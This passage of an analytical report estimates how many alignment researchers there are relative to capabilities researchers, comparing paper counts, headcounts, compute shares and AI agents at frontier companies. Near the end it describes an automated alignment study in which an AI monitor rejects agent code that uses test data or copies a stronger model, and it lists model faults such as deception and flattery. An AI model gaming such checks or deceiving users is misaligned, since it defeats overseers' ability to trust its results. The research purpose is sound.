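| 2020 | 34 (0.5%) | 26 (0.7%) |
| 2021 and 2022 | 126 (0.7%) | 79 (0.8%) |
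| 2023 | 160 (1.5%) | 101 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 580 (4.0%) | 370 (4.2%) |
| 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 744 (6.1%) |
| 2026 | Not covered | 999 (8.3%), before NeurIPS |

The two counts agree closely, but they are not independent. They cover some of the same conferences, use similar definitions of safety, and both rely on language models from DeepSeek.

In Silva's data, safety papers roughly doubled every year from 2020 to 2025, while McAleese's count of technical FTEs grew by about 21% a year. Some of the difference may come from how papers are classified, since researchers' robustness work shifted from the reliability class to the safety class when they moved from image classifiers to language models.

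The topics of safety papers changed as well. Work on understanding models, mostly interpretability, fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act, fell from 18% to under 1%. Its number of papers rose slightly, from about six to about eight, but its share fell because work on other topics grew much faster. The 2020 percentages are based on only 34 papers.

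Other bibliometric estimates give quite different shares. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety-related articles released between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, also gave 2%, for 2017 to 2022. ETO defines safety research much more broadly than Silva does, including work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias, but its denominator is broader still because it covers all AI research.

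The share is far higher with a narrow denominator. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares papers on generative AI from a set of companies and universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. Papers on safety and reliability made up 438 of the 3,140 university papers (14%) and 255 of the 1,272 company papers (20%).

### What paper counts and headcounts each miss

Paper counts include people whom the lists of organisations leave out. The LessWrong count searched the full text of safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found such a link in 5 of 9 papers from 2019 and in 150 of 954 (16%) from 2026, though it missed an estimated tenth of the organisations' affiliations. Most of the recent growth in safety papers has therefore come from people whom a count based on organisations would probably miss.

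Silva's paper count also applies the same rules to every year, whereas McAleese's growth rate depends partly on when he heard of each organisation.

Headcounts include people whose work never reaches a conference. METR and the UK AI Security Institute together have 81 FTEs in McAleese's list, yet Silva found only 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations in six years. Much of this work comes out as reports and blog posts. Delaney and colleagues gave several reasons why companies leave safety research unpublished: it could help competitors, it could have national security implications, or nobody wants to spend the time writing it up.

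Authorship also reveals little about how much time someone spends on safety. Someone who spends a week on one safety paper and the rest of the year on something else is listed as an author just like someone who works only on safety. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) identified 9,634 authors at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 who had papers on safety but none on ethics. Only 1,233 of them had written more than one such paper.

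### Why a safety label is weak evidence

Counting alignment researchers by topic or by employer means largely accepting the label "safety" without checking it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything apart from how capable a model is.

The researchers gave 26 chat models twelve capabilities tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined the results into a single capabilities score for each model, using a statistical method that finds the one dimension along which the models differ most. That score explained about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capabilities and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse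 on the safety benchmark. They regarded a correlation under 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising very capable models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
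| GCG | Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied rose with general capabilities. A company that trains a larger model can therefore expect higher scores on those benchmarks and report them as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" and suggested that it happens because people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their work as safety to appeal to grantmakers.

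The result compares different models, so it doesn't discredit a study that shows a new method makes a given model safer. Ren and colleagues accepted that researchers can control for capabilities in this way, but thought that later users of a benchmark tend to drop the practice. The result also comes from models that are now old, such as Llama-3.

Silva's later work put reliability in a separate class, partly so that general improvements would not count as safety. When Silva re-sorted 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety, only 27% stayed in the safety class. The rest went to general machine learning (32%), reliability (31%) and ethics (10%).

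Most papers that pass the narrower test still depend on the kind of evidence Ren and colleagues questioned, since 94% of Silva's safety papers rely on automated metrics. Nearly a quarter of these papers are about alignment training or scalable oversight, two areas where Ren and colleagues found high correlations. More than a third are about interpretability, which they did not test because it had no well-established benchmarks.

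This doesn't justify halving the count of alignment researchers, because half of the benchmarks don't necessarily account for half of the researchers, and some people who use a poor benchmark do good work. But the label alone isn't enough to show that someone's work makes AI safer in any way other than by making it more capable.

### From the strictest definition to the loosest

A strict count could start with McAleese's 604 FTEs and remove everyone whose main subject is something other than AI systems acting against human intentions. That would exclude the UK AI Security Institute and METR (81 FTEs together), five AI security groups (21 in total), the forecasting group Epoch (5) and the Stanford Center for AI Safety (20), leaving about 480. Leech had cited the Stanford centre in 2020 as an example of academics doing relevant work without mentioning AGI or alignment, and McAleese later counted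 it as part of the dedicated field. This count is harsh because some people at the excluded organisations do work on alignment.

A loose count could start from about 890, which is McAleese's total using Glass.ai's broader figures for the AI companies, and add the authors who work elsewhere. Roytburg and Miller found about 3.2 authors per paper, and at that rate Silva's 1,282 safety papers from 2025 had about 4,100 authors. If 84% of them have no link to a known safety organisation or funder, as in the LessWrong count, about 3,450 are not included in the 890. How many FTEs they add depends on how much of their time goes to safety, which nobody has measured.

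| Definition | Technical FTEs |
|---|---|
| McAleese's list, without evaluators, security groups, forecasters and the Stanford centre | About 480 |
| McAleese's list | 604 |
| The same list with Glass.ai's company figures | About 890 |
| Adding outside authors at a quarter of their time | About 1,750 |
| Adding outside authors at half of their time | About 2,600 |

A broader count would be hard to defend because Roytburg and Miller's 9,634 authors include everyone who wrote even one paper in six years, and most of the papers that Silva re-sorted were not about the safety of advanced AI. The defensible range for alignment researchers is therefore about 480 to 2,600 FTEs, a more than fivefold difference.

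## The size of the capabilities workforce and the ratios that result

People who quote the ratio nearly always put the number of capabilities researchers at 100,000, as Todd and Aschenbrenner did. Aschenbrenner also gave his reasoning, so readers can check it.

### Where the 100,000 came from

Aschenbrenner inferred the size of the capabilities workforce from the 30,000 people he believed had attended the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2021. That number is close to the 29,540 shown in a chart in the Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*, a yearly compendium of statistics about AI. The editors warn in a footnote that ICML used the number of session visitors as a proxy for attendees, which explains the high count.

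ICML met online in 2021, so a session visitor could have been anyone who opened a talk, and someone who opened several may have been counted more than once. ICML still links to that year's talks, papers and tutorials for people who never registered, although the organisers may have made these public only after the event.

The organisers' fact sheets for two later meetings, ICML (2024) and ICML (2026), list attendance in 2021 as 8,863, less than a third of 29,540. The online format can't explain the difference, because ICML was also online in 2020 and recorded 10,806 people. Yet most readers will meet that explanation. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) republishes the AI Index series and attributes the 2021 spike to the online format, without mentioning session visitors.

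Aschenbrenner's 100,000 was about 3.3 times his attendance figure, and the same multiple of the corrected figure, 8,863, is about 29,500. He cited attendance only to make the loose point that a field must be several times larger than any one of its meetings, and the corrected figure supports a field of 30,000 about as well as the old one supported 100,000. An estimate of 100,000 therefore needs other evidence. Leech had already provided some in 2020, when he estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI, not counting anyone in industry.

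### Why attendance is a poor measure

Conference attendance can grow much faster than the number of machine learning researchers, because it depends on the venue, the format and how many places the organisers offer. By the opening day of its 2026 meeting in Seoul, ICML had 20,456 people attending in person and 2,333 online, or about 22,800 in all, nearly triple the little over 8,000 at the previous year's meeting in Vancouver. General registration sold out for the first time in 2026.

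Conference attendance overstates the number of capabilities researchers because many attendees have other roles. ICML describes its participants as a mixture of academic and industrial researchers, entrepreneurs, engineers, graduate students and postdocs. Students make up a large share of attendees. When the organisers of a 2021 workshop for women in machine learning surveyed participants, almost half of the respondents were PhD students and about 1.2% were university faculty, according to the Stanford AI Index. One workshop isn't a sample of the field, and PhD students do a great deal of its research. But anyone who leaves them out of the capabilities count should also leave them out of the alignment count.

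Alignment researchers also go to these conferences. Safety papers made up 6% to 8% of the LessWrong count's totals for 2025 and 2026. If people divided in the same way as papers, a field of 100,000 would include 6,000 to 8,000 people who write safety papers, and subtracting them would lower the denominator by only 6% to 8%. They would outnumber the 2,600 FTEs at the top of the defensible range for alignment researchers because most of them work on safety only part-time.

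Attendance figures also leave out many researchers. Most people in machine learning miss any given conference because they had no paper accepted, couldn't get a visa or travel money, or work somewhere that doesn't publish. ICML received 24,661 submissions in 2026, more than it had attendees, and accepted 6,552.

Adding conferences together doesn't solve the problem, because the total counts someone three times if they attend three conferences and omits researchers who attend none. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts total attendance at the major AI conferences in 2025 at about 101,000, which is very close to Aschenbrenner's guess, but only by coincidence.

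### Counts of people who publish or build AI

Counting names on papers avoids the problem of venues. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (Zhang, 2025) describes a count by the data company Dongbi and an office of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization. They identified over 63,000 researchers in the United States and 52,000 in China from 96,961 AI papers, selected for quality, from 2015 to 2024. The two countries' total of about 115,000 exceeds Aschenbrenner's figure for the world.

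The 115,000 probably covers everyone who published during the decade. Dongbi's set has only 14,786 papers for 2024, so if all 115,000 had been active that year, each paper would have needed, on average, nearly eight authors from these two countries who appeared on no other paper. A ten-year count includes people who have since left research and students who had a minor role on one paper. Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, reports a stricter count by Digital Science, a research technology company, of 30,000 active AI researchers in China. That is a little over half of Dongbi's 52,000, although some of the gap may come from the companies' use of different databases.

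The largest count is in Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, which uses data from Zeki, a company that tracks technical talent. Zeki counts people with visible AI output, such as research papers, data repositories and new models, and calls them AI authors and inventors. For 2025 it found 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany and 34,370 in the United Kingdom. The total for the 21 countries in the chart, which do not include China, is about 523,000.

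Zeki's American figure is three and a half times Dongbi's, so the two companies are clearly counting different kinds of people. Zeki counts someone who released a useful dataset, but Dongbi counts them only if they also wrote one of the selected papers. Healthcare and bioinformatics, computer vision and software engineering are among the most common specialisations in Zeki's data. About 42% of the Americans in the data hold a PhD.

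| Source of the count | Who it covers | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leech | Academic computer scientists working on AI, worldwide | 2020 | 84,000 to 103,000 |
| Stanford AI Index | Session visitors at ICML | 2021 | 29,540 |
| ICML | Recorded attendance at ICML | 2021 | 8,863 |
| Aschenbrenner | Everyone doing machine learning research, a guess | 2023 | 100,000 or more |
| Dongbi | Authors of selected AI papers in the United States and China | 2015 to 2024 | About 115,000 |
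| Digital Science | Active AI researchers in China | July 2025 | 30,000 |
| Zeki | People with visible AI output in 21 countries, without China | 2025 | About 523,000 |

Dongbi's definition can be extended, very roughly, to the rest of the world. The United States has 42% of the people in Zeki's data. If it also had 42% of the authors outside China who meet Dongbi's definition, there would be about 150,000 such authors outside China, and about 200,000 including China's 52,000. Aschenbrenner's 100,000 is therefore towards the low end of the counts that cover many countries, although the evidence he gave for it was wrong.

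It may still be about right as a measure of effort. Dongbi and Zeki count people, whereas most counts of alignment researchers are in FTEs. If the people in Zeki's data spent on average a fifth of their working time on AI research, they would amount to about 105,000 FTEs. No one appears to have measured the fraction, and a tenth or a half would be as easy to defend.

### Broad and narrow denominators

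All of these counts use a broad denominator that includes everyone who does AI research of any kind. In a footnote to his 2022 count, McAleese wrote that his own estimate would be far lower than Todd's 100,000, because he would count only people who push the state of the art forward as capabilities researchers. He gave no number, but he thought that capabilities researchers almost certainly still outnumber safety researchers.

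His narrow denominator suits the relative argument better, because most AI researchers do nothing to hasten the arrival of systems that humans can't supervise. But it is harder to apply than it sounds, as three cases show.

A hospital researcher who trains a neural network to find tumours in scans counts under the broad definition, and she is typical of Zeki's healthcare specialists. She almost certainly doesn't count under McAleese's definition, because a better tumour detector brings nobody nearer to a general system. There are exceptions, such as the group working on biomedical images that designed the U-Net, a network for outlining cells, in 2015. Nobody could have classified that group correctly at the time, because engineers only later used the design in popular image generators.

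A chip engineer who designs processors for training large models may never have written a machine learning paper, so Dongbi would miss her and Leech would have had no reason to include her. Zeki might find her, since hardware is one of its specialisations. Yet faster chips are a large part of why models improve, so judged by effect, she has a better claim to be a capabilities researcher than the radiology researcher does. The narrow group, defined by effect, therefore excludes most machine learning researchers but includes some people outside the broad group.

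A pre-training engineer at a frontier company works on the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of text. She counts as a capabilities researcher under any definition. She is also the easiest of the three for a bibliometric count to miss, because her employer treats her work as a trade secret. Using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, Stanford HAI reports that companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 (91.6%). In 2024, companies accounted for only 11.5% of AI publications with a known affiliation. The developers of 80 of the 95 models released no training code. A count of authors is therefore least reliable for the company researchers whom the narrow denominator is meant to include.

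The narrow group is better estimated from the staff of the companies that build the leading models. Three companies, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, released 42 of the 95 notable models in 2025. Olson's column counted more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in March 2026. This total includes salespeople, lawyers and safety staff, so it overstates the number of capabilities researchers there. It also leaves out Meta, Microsoft and every Chinese company. Zhang gives Dongbi's number of AI researchers at some of the largest firms: 2,569 at Google, 2,461 at Microsoft (714 of them in China), 992 at Tencent and 633 at Alibaba, or 6,655 in total. Many of these people don't work on frontier models, and the count leaves out engineers who publish nothing.

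Both numbers suggest that thousands or low tens of thousands of people push the state of the art forward, though neither is a count of them. A figure of 10,000 is therefore fair for the narrow denominator, but only as an illustration.

### The ratios

The table divides three estimates of the capabilities workforce by three estimates of the number of alignment researchers. McAleese counted 300 alignment researchers for 2022 and 600 for 2025. The 1,200 is the top of the range that one commenter inferred from McAleese's revisions. The last column rounds Zeki's total down to 500,000.

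| Alignment researchers | Against 10,000 (narrow, illustrative) | Against 100,000 (Aschenbrenner) | Against 500,000 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 33:1 | 333:1 | 1,667:1 |
| 600 | 17:1 | 167:1 | 833:1 |
| 1,200 | 8:1 | 83:1 | 417:1 |

The ratio depends far more on how the capabilities workforce is defined than on how alignment researchers are counted. Raising the alignment count from 300 to 1,200 divides the number of capabilities workers per alignment researcher by four, while moving from the broadest definition of the capabilities workforce to the narrow one divides it by fifty. Whether Anthropic has 40 alignment researchers or 119 is therefore the smaller uncertainty.

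Both sides of the ratio should also be defined equally strictly. If only people who push the frontier forward count as capabilities researchers, then only people working directly on misaligned AI should count as alignment researchers. The strict count of 480 alignment FTEs against 10,000 capabilities researchers gives about 21:1. The loose count of 2,600, which includes outside authors at half time, should be compared with a broad capabilities count, and gives 38:1 against 100,000 and about 200:1 against Zeki's total. Mixing strict and loose definitions gives anything from 4:1 to over 1,000:1, so an advocate on either side could pick the mixture that suits them.

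Paper counts handle this better because the same rule determines what both numbers include. In Silva's 2025 data, safety papers were 6.4% of all papers at ten leading conferences, or about 15 other papers for each safety paper. The LessWrong count gives about 11 to one for 2026. These ratios are much lower than 167:1, largely because paper counts include authors who work on safety only occasionally. They also compare safety papers with all other papers, including the radiology researcher's.

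Both counts should also come from the same year. An easy mistake is to divide Aschenbrenner's 100,000 for 2023 by McAleese's 600 for 2025. The result is 167:1, which makes the ratio look as if it had halved in two years, when only the alignment count has been updated. If the capabilities field had grown by 10% a year, the 2025 ratio would be about 200:1. At 30% a year the field would have reached 169,000 and the ratio would be about 280:1. At 40% a year it would have reached 196,000 and the ratio would be about 327:1, almost the same as in 2023. Some of the rise in the alignment count from 300 to 600 also comes from McAleese's longer list of organisations, so even these ratios overstate how fast alignment was catching up.

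### Ratios inside the companies

The relative argument is strongest at the companies that build frontier models, where alignment and capabilities staff work on the same systems. Most companies publish their total headcount only occasionally and rarely say how many employees do safety research, so the published ratios compare estimates of safety staff with total headcount.

By Aschenbrenner's 2023 figures, about 7 of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees were on its scalable alignment team, or about one in 57. Other OpenAI employees also worked on safety, so this ratio overstates the imbalance.

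OpenAI then expanded this work. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work on controlling systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, put its size at about 20. In May 2024 both men left and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike went to Anthropic, and Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) lists him as Anthropic's head of alignment science. A move like his changes the ratio at both companies but not the worldwide ratio. Counting named teams can also mislead, because a count of Superalignment members would have dropped from 20 to zero even if most of them had continued the same projects under another manager.

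McAleese put OpenAI's technical safety staff at 15 FTEs in 2025. A reader of his count put OpenAI's whole workforce at about 3,000 by then, up from about 300 in 2021. That gives about 200 employees for each safety researcher, compared with 57 two years earlier. The 2025 ratio uses a wider definition of safety staff, which should have made it lower, so the deterioration is probably real, although McAleese was guessing from outside the company.

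Anthropic has the best-documented total. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* takes it from the IPO registration statement the company filed in October 2026. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. At a constant growth rate, it would have had about 2,000 in September 2025, when McAleese counted 40 safety FTEs there, and about 3,000 in March 2026, when Glass.ai counted 119 under its broader definition. The ratios are then 50:1 and 25:1, but nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from the change of definition.

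Comparing the 119 with the 5,300 would give a ratio of 45:1, but these figures also come from different dates. The company added some 2,000 people in the six months between them, and presumably some of those people work on safety.

The data for Google DeepMind are the least complete. It had at least 1,000 staff in 2023, and McAleese and one of his readers estimated that it had 30 to 40 safety researchers in 2025, which gives about 25 to 33 employees per safety researcher. The true ratio is probably higher, because the reader who quoted OpenAI's growth also said that DeepMind had more than tripled in size since 2021.

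| Company | Date | Safety staff | All staff | Staff per safety researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023 | About 7, on one team | About 400 | 57 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 15 | About 3,000 | 200 |
| Anthropic | 2023 | 20 to 30 | Somewhat over 100 | About 4 |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | 40 | About 2,000, interpolated | 50 |
| Anthropic | March 2026 | 119, broad definition | About 3,000, interpolated | 25 |
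| Google DeepMind | 2023 | 10 to 20 | Over 1,000 | 50 to 100 |
| All three, with xAI | March 2026 | 373, broad definition | Over 11,000 | 30 |

Anthropic's row for 2023 is the outlier, and its ratio has worsened more than anyone's. Some of that change comes from a research group growing into a business. A company with 100 employees is mostly researchers, while one with 5,000 also has sales, legal and customer support staff, who don't work on making models more capable. If half of Anthropic's 3,000 staff in March 2026 did research or engineering, its ratio would be about 13:1 rather than 25:1. The headcount comes from its registration statement, but the half is invented for illustration, and the true share could be well above or below it.

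### Whether the ratio is widening

The reader of McAleese's 2025 count who quoted OpenAI's growth also thought that capabilities research was growing by something like 30% to 40% a year, against McAleese's 21% for technical alignment. At 30%, the ratio would rise by about 7% a year (1.30 ÷ 1.21) and double in a little under ten years. At 40%, it would rise by about 16% a year (1.40 ÷ 1.21) and double in a little under five. If alignment has been growing by between 20% and 25% a year, which fits the available counts about as well, the ratio would rise by between 4% and 17% a year.

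As evidence, the reader said that OpenAI's workforce had grown tenfold since 2021, that Anthropic's and DeepMind's had more than tripled, and that the number of machine learning papers published each year had roughly doubled every two years. Over four years, a tenfold rise is 78% a year and a tripling is 32%. Doubling every two years is 41% a year. A range of 30% to 40% is a reasonable summary of the two lower figures, but one measures company workforces and the other measures papers, and neither is a count of capabilities researchers.

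The claim holds up for papers at the leading conferences. Dividing the number of safety papers by their share of the total gives about 10,700 papers in 2023 and 20,000 in 2025 for the ten conferences in Silva's data, or growth of about 37% a year. The three conferences in the LessWrong count grew by about 35% a year over the same period. Submissions to ICML grew faster still, from roughly 9,500 in 2024 (estimated from about 2,600 accepted papers and a 27.5% acceptance rate) to 24,661 in 2026.

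Broader measures of research give a much lower growth rate. Stanford HAI found that AI publications of all kinds rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, or 9% a year, but by only 6.3% in 2024. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that between 2019 and 2024, English-language AI articles grew by 119% from China and 35% from the United States, or about 17% and 6% a year. Dongbi's selected papers fell from 17,074 in 2023 to 14,786 in 2024. One explanation for the difference is that researchers have been moving their work to the leading conferences faster than the field has been adding people. Researchers may also be writing more papers each, in which case even the 35% overstates the growth in the number of researchers.

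There is little direct evidence on how many capabilities researchers there are. By Dongbi's count, the number of AI researchers in China rose from under 10,000 in 2015 to 52,000 in 2024, or at least 20% a year. That is about the same as McAleese's growth rate for alignment researchers, so it would leave the ratio flat. But Dongbi's count appears to be cumulative, so it would not fall when researchers leave the field.

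More seriously, the reader's comparison counts papers and company staff on one side and FTEs at a list of organisations on the other. Even with the same measure on both sides, the result depends on which measure is used.

| Measure | Growth in capabilities, per year | Growth in alignment or safety, per year | What happens to the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's estimate, against McAleese's FTEs | 30% to 40% | 21% | Rises by 7% to 16% a year |
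| All AI publications, against McAleese's FTEs | 9% | 21% | Falls by about 10% a year |
| Papers at ten leading conferences, 2023 to 2025 | 34% (papers not about safety) | 183% | Falls from about 66:1 to 15:1 |
| OpenAI staff, against McAleese's figures for OpenAI's safety staff | 78% (2021 to 2025) | 14% (2022 to 2025) | Rises by about 55% a year |

Only the last two rows compare like with like, and they show opposite trends. In published research, safety has grown much faster than everything else, though part of the difference may come from how papers are classified. At OpenAI, the safety staff has grown much more slowly than the company. The OpenAI row rests on two of McAleese's guesses, 10 people in 2022 and 15 in 2025. An error of five in either would change the 14% annual growth rate a great deal, but it would not close the gap. Even if OpenAI had 40 safety researchers in 2025, their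 number would have grown by 59% a year from 10, still more slowly than the company's staff.

Which trend matters depends on why someone wants the ratio. For someone who fears that frontier companies will build systems before anyone knows how to control them, the relevant trend is the one within those companies. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the ratio of total staff to safety researchers was several times higher in 2025 than in 2023. The ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers rose less, and how much less depends on how many of the new employees were hired to sell the models rather than build them.

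## Compute and AI agents as research effort that headcounts miss

To test a new method for making models honest, a researcher has to train a model with it, ask that model and an untreated copy the same questions, and compare their answers. Each step needs chips. If she can run one experiment a week and a capabilities researcher can run twenty, a headcount still records one researcher on each side.

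In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that the pace of capabilities research rises with the square root of the computing power, or compute, behind it. If the same rule held for the two researchers above, the second, with twenty times the compute, would work about 4.5 times as fast as the first. Gan also tries other exponents.

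Most recent safety papers are about training, attacking or inspecting models, which takes compute. Some alignment work needs very little. Agent foundations is mostly mathematics, and Anthropic has warned that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort because some of the research relies more on human expertise. Most of the people in McAleese's 2025 count work at institutes, universities and non-profits that don't train frontier models, and his table doesn't show how much compute they can use.

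### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use vast amounts of compute to run it at scale. Aschenbrenner, who had published his 300:1 comparison that year, is listed as a contributor to the announcement.

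One source told Kahn (2024), for the Fortune report *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the promised 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year. The 20% was also a share of only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If, to take an invented example, the company doubled its compute every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would be 5% of the total in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth.

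Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% on any of these readings. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, including the spare capacity that researchers could ask for between quarterly budgets. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage blocked its more ambitious ideas. Most of the sources thought the problem had worsened after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike, the team's co-leader, wrote publicly as he left that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

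Kahn's sources were all anonymous, and OpenAI has published no figures that would confirm or refute their account. If the sources were right, a headcount would have missed the shortage of chips. The team had about 25 people when OpenAI dissolved it, and getting all the promised chips would not have changed that number.

### Proposals for a minimum share

According to Gan, a 2024 Science article by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That would allow at most two dollars of other research for each dollar spent on those two areas. The budgets cover salaries as well as chips. "Ethical use" also includes work left out of counts of alignment researchers, so the share for alignment alone could be much smaller than a third.

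In August 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, applied the idea to compute. It suggests that the government could require companies to use "some percent" of their compute for outside customers and some percent for safety research, preferably research that outsiders can inspect. Companies would keep the rest for capabilities. A 100% customer minimum would amount to a pause, because any chips that customers didn't use would have to stand idle.

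AI companies also use compute to serve customers, a use that has no equivalent in the headcount ratio. A company can raise safety's share of compute by serving fewer customers, which doesn't delay capabilities research, or by slowing that research.

### A worked allocation

Gan's paper compares these two sources. It models one AI company over 18 months, from the point at which AI can automate coding to the point at which it outperforms the best human experts. The company initially allocates 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The ratio of capabilities to safety compute is therefore 10:1, regardless of how many capabilities researchers the company employs for each alignment researcher.

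These shares are assumptions of a scenario, not measurements, and Gan labels them "Assumed" in the paper's list of inputs.

Suppose the company doubles safety's share of compute to 10%. If the extra 5% comes from compute that serves customers, the ratio falls to 5:1 and capabilities advance as fast as before. If it comes from capabilities research, the ratio falls to 4.5:1 and capabilities advance about 5% more slowly. Either way, the ratio falls by at least half, but the company learns about safety only about a fifth faster. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns something just by studying the models it has deployed, and that the other half rises with the square root of safety's share.

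The compute ratio also depends on when it is measured. In the best schedule Gan found for taking safety compute from customers, within a limit on how much service they lose, safety starts with more than a third of all compute. Its share then falls in steps, reaching the 5% floor halfway through the development of capabilities. The ratio of capabilities compute to safety compute rises from below 1.5:1 to 10:1 over that period, so a measurement taken late in the process would make a cautious company look like one that had done nothing special.

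The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Anthropic. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report three things, including how they allocate compute. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the company's own figure of about 6% for the share of its AI research compute that went to safety in a sample week in July. At that share, nearly 16 units went to everything else for each unit that went to safety. Anthropic called the figure conservative because, when compute advanced safety and capabilities equally, the company counted it as capabilities. The figure also covers only one week, and Gan notes that the company used best-effort labels to sort the compute.

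| Source | Safety's share | Ratio to other research | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and co-authors | At least a third of research budgets | At most 2:1 | Proposal |
| Gan | 5% of all compute, against 50% for capabilities | 10:1 | Assumption of a scenario |
| Anthropic, all AI research | About 6% of research compute | About 16:1 | Company's estimate for one week |
| Anthropic, research done by AI | About 12% of that research's compute | About 7:1 | Company's estimate for the same week |

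Gan's scenario is therefore somewhat more favorable to safety than Anthropic's own accounts. The 16:1 ratio also lies between the rough staff ratios of 25:1 and 13:1 for Anthropic in March 2026, so the company seems to divide people and chips in similar proportions. Kahn's reporting suggests that OpenAI's Superalignment team was much shorter of chips than of people, but neither company has published enough to make the comparison properly.

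### AI agents as researchers

The last row of the table covers research that AI systems do. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running it and acting on the results. Companies now use large numbers of agents in their laboratories, and no published count of alignment researchers includes these agents.

Anthropic uses a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI to rate how much of its research and development its Claude models do, from no AI involvement to AI working without any human involvement. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads" the work, which Anthropic defines as completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work by August 2026, up from less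 than 1% in February. At least 90% of the work was at or above the third-highest level, at which AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and none was fully autonomous.

Anthropic's figure for the share of its AI R&D work that Claude leads, 26%, comes from an index it built from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company accepts that there is no standard method for such measurements and that it is risky to have AI evaluate work that AI produced. The figure is best read as a company's estimate of a fast-rising quantity.

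About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, more than five times the company's number of employees. Safety work accounted for 12% of AI-run research compute in July. If that share also held for these agents, and each used the same amount of compute, about 3,600 of them would have been working on safety and 26,400 on everything else. The safety figure is six times McAleese's worldwide count of technical alignment researchers.

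But 3,600 agents are not 3,600 FTEs. An agent may run for a few minutes or for days, and much of its output may be worthless. Agents also need people to set their tasks and check some of their work, and those people are scarce. Anthropic's systems flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review, and staff see about 50 of them.

### What automated alignment researchers have done

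It is better to judge the agents by what they achieve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 against ten known faults in models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and leaks of private information. The researchers worked at or with Anthropic.

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel, each repeating the same cycle for up to 48 hours:

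1. Choose a training method and write it up as a short paper, before seeing any result.
2. Submit the code to a separate AI monitor, which rejects it if it uses test data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. Train a small open model with the method for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. Have a separate program score the trained model, and share the result with the other four.

Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed, combined across three to five tests with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps would score 40%, though the ordinary average is 57%. A method that made no progress on one of the tests would score zero overall, so the agents couldn't score well by improving on one test and ignoring the others. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

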